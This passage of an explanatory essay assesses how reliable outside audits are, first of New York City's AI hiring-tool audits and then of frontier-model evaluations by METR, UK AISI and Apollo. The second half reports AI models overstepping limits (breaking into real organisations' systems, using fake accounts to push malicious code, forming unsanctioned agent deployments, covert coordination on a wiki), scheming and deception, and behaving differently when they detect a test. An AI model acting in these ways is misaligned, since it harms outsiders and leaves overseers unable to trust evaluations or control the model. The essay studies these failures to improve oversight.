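Finally, the data in an audit may come from other companies. The city lets an auditor pool results from several employers, even if they hire for different jobs, and a company using a tool for the first time doesn't have to contribute any. An applicant who reads a bank's audit may therefore learn mostly how the tool treated applicants to shops and airlines.

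### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

Few employers seem to publish audits. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 Cornell students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted a report.

The researchers call a missing report "null compliance" because nobody outside the company can tell whether it breaks the law. The employer may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or may have had an audit and hidden it. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them. The study is good evidence that the law gives employers too much discretion, but the 373 missing reports aren't evidence of how good or bad the audits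 are.

Of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that the students did find, only nine were below 0.8, which is suspiciously few. In a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups. Employers have reason to hide such results because a rejected applicant could use them in a discrimination suit that costs far more than the city's fines. The published ratios therefore probably make hiring tools look fairer than they are, even if every auditor calculated them correctly.

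### What the auditors told researchers

The companion study, *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), is based on interviews with 16 auditors and other experts in the second half of 2023. The interviewees came from fields such as social statistics, software engineering, human resources and occupational psychology. They disagreed about what an auditor should do. Some prepared clients for an audit, some carried it out, some advised on fixing the problems and some certified that another firm had done an audit properly. Two rejected the title "auditor". For some early audits, employers used another of their own departments, which is hard to reconcile with the city's guidance on independence.

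The auditors' main practical problem was getting data, which was due more to a flaw in the law than to a lack of skill. The law places duties on employers, but the vendor often holds the records and has little reason to share them. One interviewee described the vendor as an adversary and had to be "kind of aggressive" to get what the audit needed.

Other stories reflect badly on auditors or their clients. The city forbids audits based on guesses about applicants' race or sex, but interviewees said that auditors often inferred both from names. One client had no data on sex and assumed an even split because the national population is about half male. One interviewee pointed out that an auditor acting in bad faith could easily pick rows of data that would give "stellar results".

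The researchers heard about these practices in interviews but did not watch any audits, so they can't tell how common the practices are. Some auditors declined to take part, and careless auditors were probably less willing to talk. The interviews do show that at least some auditors understood the weaknesses of their method, which is mildly reassuring about their competence.

### Random scores and missing applicants

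The best evidence on the quality of these audits comes from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025). The researchers spent hundreds of hours collecting every Local Law 144 audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits, each of one tool for one kind of job, in 44 reports by 11 auditors. Some of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns against biased hiring software, but they published their data and code so others can check the results.

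Some of the audits were clearly bad. In at least one, the applicants' scores came from a random-number function. Random scores have nothing to do with how the tool behaves, and with enough of them every group's ratio will be close to 1. In other audits, the selection rate didn't match the numbers of applicants and selections in the same table. Rounding could explain only some of these mismatches.

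City rules let auditors use test data when an employer has too few real records, and 16% of the reports did so. The agency deliberately set no requirements for such data, so an auditor who used random numbers may not have broken any rule. But anyone qualified to do the audit should have known the result was worthless.

Missing information was a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If a group has n known applicants, of whom s were selected, and x more applicants are of unknown race, the group's true selection rate lies between

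s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x).

In the bank example, suppose another 100 people applied without stating their race. The table shows how much they could change the ratio for Black applicants if the rate for white applicants stayed at 50%.

| The 100 unknown applicants | Black selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in a standard audit | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0.6 |
| All Black, none selected | 60 of 300 (20%) | 0.4 |
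| All Black, all selected | 160 of 300 (53%) | 1.07 |

By this method, 70% of the published ratios could really be below 0.8. This is a worst case, since the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. The law requires auditors to report how many applicants they left out but not how this could affect the ratios, though a good auditor would have explained that anyway.

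Some auditors instead drew firm conclusions. BABL AI reported that Eightfold's tool for matching people to jobs had "passed" its standards, although the audits lacked race or sex data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published BABL AI audit in which a tool had failed. BABL AI may be lenient, or its clients may not publish failed audits.

More than half of the audits (53%) included at least one ratio below 0.8. This is roughly consistent with *Null Compliance*, which counted individual ratios rather than audits and found nine out of 386 below 0.8. Its reports contained about 30 ratios each, and if every ratio had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, about half of such reports would include at least one. The comparison is only rough, because ratios in the same report are not independent. The 53% figure does show that auditors often reported results their clients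 would not have liked, and that some clients published them.

### One problem or seventeen?

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law over the law's first two years. The city agency that enforces the law had looked at 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency had not used its own workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

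The comptroller's staff also called the city's 311 helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the agency. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer. Since the agency relied mainly on complaints, it had little chance of finding employers that had skipped the audit.

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 potential violations concerned audit quality, auditors' independence, data and methods, and public posting. They work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits. Employers are responsible for posting a summary in the right place on their websites, so not every potential violation indicates a bad audit. The state's review is much stronger evidence about the city's enforcement than about auditors' skill.

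The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but would not commit to fully investigating the potential violations. Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with a larger budget, more staff and an interest in algorithmic decisions. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools.

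### Would two auditors get the same result?

None of these studies had two auditors assess the same tool using the same data, so they can't show how closely auditors agree. Gerchick and colleagues' collection of audits covers some tools that two firms examined. For example, Conductor AI audited Covey's tool in 2023, and Idiro Analytics audited it in 2024. But the tool and its applicants may have changed between the audits, so a difference in the results would be weak evidence that the auditors disagree.

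Auditors seem to interpret even simple instructions differently. An impact ratio should never be above 1, because the auditor divides by the highest rate, yet 54% of the audits contained at least one ratio above 1. Most of these came from DCI, which explained in its reports that it combines data differently. The figure reflects one firm's method more than widespread mistakes, but a reader who compared DCI's ratios with another firm's could still draw the wrong conclusion.

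A researcher could test auditors properly and inexpensively by sending five firms the same file of 10,000 applications, with race missing from a fifth of them, and comparing the ratios they reported. The firms should agree on the arithmetic, so any differences would come from their choices about which records to include. An auditor's judgement matters most in those choices, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that New York's rules leave much of the evidence-gathering to the auditor.

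### Faulty measures outside New York

Auditors elsewhere may choose a measure that doesn't suit the system. The 38% figure for faulty AI governance tools, which the UK government cited in its doubts about certification, comes from *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), a review by the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group, of guides and software that governments and international bodies use to assess AI. VentureBeat's *Many AI governance tools include faulty AI fixes, report finds* gives the sample as 18 tools, which would mean seven were faulty, but Biometric Update's *WPF calls for NIST and OECD to take over standard setting* gives it as more than 30.

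A tool counted as "faulty" if it mentioned, recommended or incorporated at least one of three measures that scholars have shown to be problematic. One is the four-fifths rule, which some tools apply to decisions unrelated to American hiring. A guide that only mentioned the rule would count the same as software that used it to approve a system. The 38% is therefore not an estimate of how many audits are wrong, but it does show that official backing is a poor guarantee of a good method.

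A faulty measure can also lead to a harmful fix. For example, older people have more heart disease, so a hospital's software might pick out 10% of older patients and 2% of younger ones for a heart check. The impact ratio would be 0.2, which looks very poor. To raise it to 0.8, the hospital would have to check many healthy young people or miss many older ones who are ill.

### Audits that led to a fix

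The New York audits provide little evidence of repairs. Gerchick and colleagues found 13 reports from 2023 that had a follow-up in 2024, but without version numbers they often couldn't tell whether a better ratio came from a better tool or from different applicants.

Researchers whom no company had hired provide a clearer case. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' software for identifying a person's sex from a photograph. Microsoft's misclassified about 21% of darker-skinned women, and IBM's about 35%. When Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji repeated the test after the companies had updated their products, those error rates had fallen to about 2% and 17%. Amazon's software, which the first test had not covered, misclassified about 31% of darker-skinned women. The comparison with Amazon suggests that publicity helped, though the companies might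 have improved their software anyway.

*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes an audit of an algorithm that DUO, the Dutch student-finance agency, had used to help decide which students to investigate for misusing grants. Investigations found that students with a migration background had faced more checks, and in November 2024 the Dutch government set aside €61 million to compensate about 10,000 students. The auditors helped establish the extent of a problem that journalists had raised in 2023.

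In both cases, the results were public and put pressure on someone who could act on them. New York's law relies on similar pressure from job seekers, but the Cornell students struggled to find the reports even though they had training and knew what to look for.

### The case for imperfect audits

One auditor defended the New York law to Groves and colleagues by calling it "the first pancake", which usually comes out badly but has to be made before the others. Another said that the audits gave clients a single document about their AI system and new language for discussing it. Some staff learned that they were entitled to a say in how their company used AI. These are small gains, and auditors have an interest in believing in them, but a company can't easily fix a tool if it has never recorded how the tool treats different groups.

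Wright and colleagues, who criticize the law harshly, make a similar argument. They think the law is most likely to help by forcing employers to measure what their tools do and ask whether they need them. One employer told the researchers it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. That reduces the number of biased algorithms in use, though the human recruiters who replace them may be no fairer.

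The published audits have also let outsiders check the auditors. The 32 companies in the city's review came from lists that Cornell researchers and the ACLU had compiled. Without published reports, no outsider would have noticed the random scores. Legislators elsewhere can now see what to require, such as a public register of audits, rules for test data and an estimate of the effect of missing applicants.

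This defence is weaker if the records don't last. New York's law does not require employers to keep old audits online, and Gerchick and colleagues found that some employers and auditors had overwritten old audits by posting new ones at the same web address.

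## How good have outside assessments of frontier models been?

Auditors of hiring tools mostly do simple arithmetic under rules that require too little of them. Assessors of frontier models face much harder questions, and the developer decides what they may see and often what they may publish. The most careful assessors have openly said how little they could establish. They have found some serious faults, but others were discovered only after a company searched its own records or a model had broken into someone else's computers.

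### Practice at the end of 2025

In the December 2025 survey by Brundage and colleagues, only a few evaluators, mainly government institutes, had seen anything that ordinary users can't, such as a model's reasoning or the developer's internal documents. Without that access, an evaluator can learn what a model does in a test, but not whether the developer has already seen it do something worse.

Readers of the results learned even less. Developers usually publish a technical report, called a system card, with each new model, and some cards mentioned outside evaluators without naming them or describing their methods. If such a card states that outside experts found no serious cyber risk, readers can't ask those experts how long they worked or whether the model attacked a practice network or answered quiz questions. The contracts were usually confidential, so readers also could not tell whether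 the developer had a right to cut the findings.

Most assessors tested what a model could do and, increasingly, whether it tended to deceive. Few examined the developer's safety culture or the controls on its live service. Developers often updated their systems without inviting the assessors back. Outside assessment was voluntary, and only a few developers took part extensively, so the published record mostly describes the developers most willing to be assessed.

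Brundage and colleagues proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to rate how much confidence an audit deserves. Suppose a lab claims that its monitoring catches 95% of the harmful actions its AI agents attempt. At AAL-1, an auditor might read the lab's test results and interview the staff who ran the test, taking much of what they say on trust. At AAL-2, the auditor would see more private information and look at the whole company, perhaps rerunning the test and finding out who reads the alerts. At AAL-3, the auditor would leave fewer assumptions unchecked. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out any important deception, such as a lab keeping its worst incidents out of the logs. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4.

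At the time of the survey, AAL-1 was the highest level reached in practice. Brundage and colleagues recommended it as a starting point for all frontier developers, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the insurer AIUC, who all have an interest in persuading labs to accept deeper audits. But their criticism of current practice is more credible because it also covers some of their own employers' work. The scale describes how much an auditor saw and checked, not whether the auditor's conclusions were right.

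### Four companies in one month

Access improved soon afterwards. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine the AI agents they used internally. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March. METR saw the companies' most capable internal models and private information about how staff used them, neither of which an ordinary pre-release test would include.

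A pilot assessment by METR concluded that the AI agents it examined plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the pilot the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risk from AI development so far, though this is METR's opinion of its own work.

Quick tests continued alongside the deeper work. In June, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before deployment, mostly using the kind of access customers have. It chose 38 of its hardest software tasks to try to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests, so the tasks could not establish that limit. The model also misread some subtle instructions and made poor choices in an open-ended research task.

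METR judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It said a more confident answer would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic. A competent assessor should be this cautious after a short test, but the caveat also means that an experienced evaluator had no harder questions left while the model was still passing some of its hardest ones.

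### METR's verdict on Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, spends 186 pages on the risks from its models as of July. Its argument about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, has eight claims, and much of the conclusion depends on three of them. Anthropic thought its models were unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. It thought it very unlikely that a model had severe misalignment that affected its behaviour everywhere and that staff had not detected. If a model did have such hidden aims, Anthropic thought its safeguards were only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

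Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication or cut any of the text, but it cut nothing. The reviewers say they made only minor changes after hearing its comments and did not change their conclusions.

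Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. But they thought so mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or its alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there was one.

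If METR is right, the low rating will stop being justified once the models become capable enough, even if Anthropic's safeguards are as good as ever. METR's agreement with Anthropic is therefore weak evidence about Anthropic's next model, and a customer who reads only that METR agreed will miss this. The agreement also came about three months after the July date that the report describes, so it could not have stopped anyone from using the models.

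Anthropic's internal report contained examples that the public version left out. These led the reviewers to believe that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a good argument for outside assessment, since even a careful reader of the public version could not have discovered the difference. Readers still don't know how much weaker the monitoring is, because the examples remain secret.

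Perhaps no company could have written an adequate report. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. A model may score well on alignment tests because its training taught it to pass them. Anthropic lists a similar problem among its report's limitations, warning that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. METR's criticism therefore applies partly to the science and not only to Anthropic. Even so, a company that relies on weak methods should expect an assessor to criticise them.

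### What METR saw a year earlier

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic shared the full and public drafts of its report and its internal review, answered written questions, and let METR interview staff. METR had never had so much access for an evaluation. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage was very low but not negligible.

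So METR saw less in October 2026 than it had a year earlier, although the models had become more capable. By then Anthropic had also raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Access was limited partly because Anthropic had engaged the reviewers before it announced its new terms for independent evaluators.

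Between those reviews, METR examined Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) again had an unredacted version and disagreed with it mainly about models that notice when someone is testing them. If a model behaves well because it has noticed the test, good results are weak evidence of how it behaves in actual use. METR still agreed in March that the risk was very low. METR (2026) explained in the full review that its confidence depended partly on people having used the model for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence against a frequent fault, but weak evidence against one that would appear only in a rare and important situation.

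| METR assessment | What METR could see | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025: Opus 4 and 4.1 | Full report, internal review, written answers, staff interviews | Sabotage risk very low but not negligible |
| March 2026: Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report and other private evidence | Sabotage risk very low, with doubts about tests the model may notice |
| February to March 2026: four companies | Best internal models and private information about their use | Small rogue deployments plausible |
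| June 2026: Mythos 5 | Customer-style access and a little extra information | Probably unable to automate long research projects; no upper limit found |
| October 2026: misalignment at Anthropic | Anthropic's internal report only | Risk probably low; evidence far from adequate to rule out misalignment |
| November 2026: research speed at Anthropic | Internal data and about 15 interviews over eleven weeks | Models improving about twice as fast as before |

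### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The last assessment in the table went much further. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the development of better AI. From August to October, a METR team worked inside the company and studied internal figures on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the team's effort at about two and a half full-time staff, or roughly six months' work for one person.

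The central estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. This estimate depends mainly on one index, for which METR calculated a ratio of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analysis choices gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. The ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR said this might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

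Publishing all these figures is a mark of good work, since a less careful assessor could have printed "twice as fast" and left out the 1.4. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help rival developers. METR's terms allowed it to disclose the removal, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can see roughly where the gaps are, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of the removed evidence, much of which METR says could plausibly be read in several ways.

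The work also showed that Anthropic's public and private reports differed. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public report in August said AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording may have been Anthropic's honest best guess, but it left out most of this uncertainty.

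METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the catastrophic risk from automated research had been low in July, but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. An auditor who checked only that the company had calculated a figure and an executive had approved it would probably have found nothing wrong. On this one question, METR's work looks closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1, though it was not an audit of the whole company.

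### What other assessors did

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Mythos 5 much more freedom. In a "capture the flag" exercise, the model had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI switched off the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic puts on its generally available models, and deliberately left the model connected to the internet. In 9 of the 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

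Nine of 43 runs is 21%, but with so few runs the true rate under those conditions could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. Repeating the exercise was still worthwhile, because if the true rate was 21%, an assessor who stopped after five runs would have had about a 31% chance of seeing nothing wrong. The 21% figure does not apply to ordinary customers, whose models have safeguards and rarely receive instructions to break into a network.

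Internet access exposed the behaviour, but it also allowed harm to outsiders. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests, which is clearly safer. But a test on a closed network may not show what a model would do to outsiders, because it has no outsiders to affect.

In 2025, Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 for deception and advised Anthropic not to release it because it schemed and deceived so often in certain test scenarios. Anthropic reported this in the model's system card. It attributed the result largely to a fault that made the early version too willing to obey harmful instructions, and said it had since dealt with it. In many of the scenarios, Apollo told the model to pursue a goal at all costs, so the results don't show how often it would deceive in everyday use. The advice was still valuable because Anthropic received it in time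 to act on it.

There is little public evidence of accountancy and certification firms assessing frontier models. Schellman's certificate for Anthropic does not cover what Anthropic's models can do, and it is not publicly clear whether Accenture (which Anthropic has named as an evaluator) or any of the Big Four has completed an audit of frontier risks. The auditors hired under the White House accord may provide clearer examples.

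### Faults that nobody caught in time

No one has published a list of the faults that outside assessors have found, and nobody knows how many they have missed. But the known misses show where assessors were not looking.

Anthropic's classifiers, the automatic filters that screen for dangerous requests, had an eleven-month gap, according to a blogger's summary of the company's August report. When Anthropic discovered the gap, it revised its past assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Outside tests can easily miss this sort of fault. An evaluator who tests a model with its filters off learns nothing about the filters, and METR's reviews of Anthropic covered sabotage, misalignment and automated research, not biology.

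Outside testers can also cause security incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cyber tests, all built by the same outside partner. Claude was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet.

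Anthropic found three of the intrusions by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did in each test, but missed the fourth. Staff discovered it in August 2026 while gathering transcripts to share with METR, so outside scrutiny helped expose it before METR had read anything. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that might have involved the internet, and found no other case as serious.

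The fourth intrusion happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Two months later, METR agreed that the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 was very low, based partly on weeks of public use. The intrusion took place in a test, so it does not contradict what METR wrote about public use. But neither Anthropic nor METR seems to have known about it at the time of the review, which shows that an absence of known incidents can be weak evidence of low risk.

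It is not publicly clear what outside testing OpenAI's models had been through before they attacked Hugging Face. METR's report on the four companies, published by early June, had warned in general terms that internal agents could act without permission. METR had seen OpenAI's best internal models from the spring, but these may not have been the ones involved in the attack. Apollo Research has pointed out that a test of the finished version would have come too late.

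Assessors also depend on companies to tell them when something has gone wrong. Moody (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board for solving tasks together. OpenAI apparently knew about this for many months before the public did. To learn of it during those months, an assessor working there would have needed either access to the incident records or an employee willing to mention it.

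### Do assessors agree with one another?

METR and Anthropic have agreed on every published risk rating described above, but METR reviewed Anthropic's argument, often using evidence Anthropic had chosen. Comparing the results of two independent teams that tested the same model without seeing each other's results would provide much better evidence. Such comparisons are rare for frontier models, as they are for hiring tools.

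Anthropic and AISI each published an investigation of what Mythos 5 had done in AISI's tests. Both found that it was the most aggressive of the models they examined and that newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum reports that they disagreed about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness that they were being tested.

The disagreement is hard to settle with more tests of the same kind. Suppose an old model misbehaves in 20% of test runs and a new one in 5%. Training might have made the new model four times less likely to misbehave. Or the new model might be just as bad as the old one but recognise the test in three-quarters of the runs and behave well in those. The published score would be 5% either way, but a customer would be much safer in the first case.

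Models can recognise some tests. Fortune (2025) reports that when Anthropic and two outside research groups tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for political flattery, the model replied that it suspected a test and would prefer them to be honest about it. The testers admitted the test was somewhat clumsy. Disguising tests better would help but may not be enough.

Testers sometimes write the beginning of a model's answer and see whether the model continues in the same way. Research from UK AISI suggests that models can also notice this. When researchers asked Claude Opus 4.5 about such text, it detected 9% to 35% of the passages that conflicted with its preferences and raised no false alarms. Models also often returned to their normal behaviour without mentioning anything odd. If a model refuses to continue a harmful plan that the tester started, the tester may therefore learn only that the model did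 not accept the plan as its own.

### What the developers changed

Developers have often responded to outside assessors by changing their documents. METR wrote two versions of its March review because Anthropic was about to revise its report on Opus 4.6. It did the same in May, when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on automated research (METR, 2026). The revisions suggest that Anthropic took the process seriously, though METR's comments may not have caused all of them. Developers can also improve a report without changing the model it describes.

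Changes to the models and their safeguards would be better evidence of how good an assessment was, but outsiders can rarely confirm them. For example, Apollo Research found a fault in an early version of Opus 4, but the account of the repair comes from Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026), outside reviewers found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring of AI agents. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its live safeguards, but METR has not verified this. The same reviewers could check the fixes by repeating their attacks, which should take much less time than finding the flaws did.

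A company can also change what it says about an incident. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a critic's complaint about a letter Anthropic sent to Congress after its models broke into other organisations' systems. In the letter, Anthropic blamed the configuration mistake rather than misaligned goals, but it later backed away from that explanation. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled this better. Both explanations could be partly true, because the mistake gave Claude the connection and Claude then used it to break in.

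### Results that depend on who is asking

Assessors usually assume that a model would give other people much the same answers as it gives them. An August 2026 Transluce experiment by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues casts doubt on this, because models responded differently depending on who the user appeared to be. Models can sometimes identify the user, since some coding tools, such as Claude Code, include the user's email address in the model's input, and models can recognize some authors from their writing style alone.

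Models including Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes reported less confidence in their own behaviour when the user seemed to be a well-known AI researcher or to work for certain AI organisations. They also reasoned more often and were less suspicious of potentially harmful requests. The effects were small on average but varied by model and by the person named.

These changes could distort tests in different directions, so an assessor can't apply one correction to every score. A model that is less suspicious of a known safety researcher may answer more of that person's harmful requests and look more dangerous than it is for the public. It may also look more honest than it is if it admits more doubt about its own behaviour to the researcher than to other users.

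A small effect can still reverse a comparison. Suppose one model answers 40 out of 1,000 harmful requests from an anonymous user and 60 from a famous researcher, while a rival answers 50 from either. The researcher would conclude that the rival is safer, and an anonymous tester would conclude the opposite. But an effect this small would not cast much doubt on AISI's finding that Mythos 5 went beyond its instructions in a fifth of runs.

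Assessors could repeat a sample of their tests under several identities and report how much the results vary. This would be easy for automated tests. It would be harder for evaluators working inside a lab, because their accounts and tools might reveal who they are, and so might their writing style, even with their email addresses removed.

Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed. Real conversations are the obvious source of such samples. Steinhardt of Transluce doubts that random sampling is enough, because it doesn't help anyone anticipate new problems. Real conversations could show whether a test result holds up in ordinary use, but only after the model has been released to the public.
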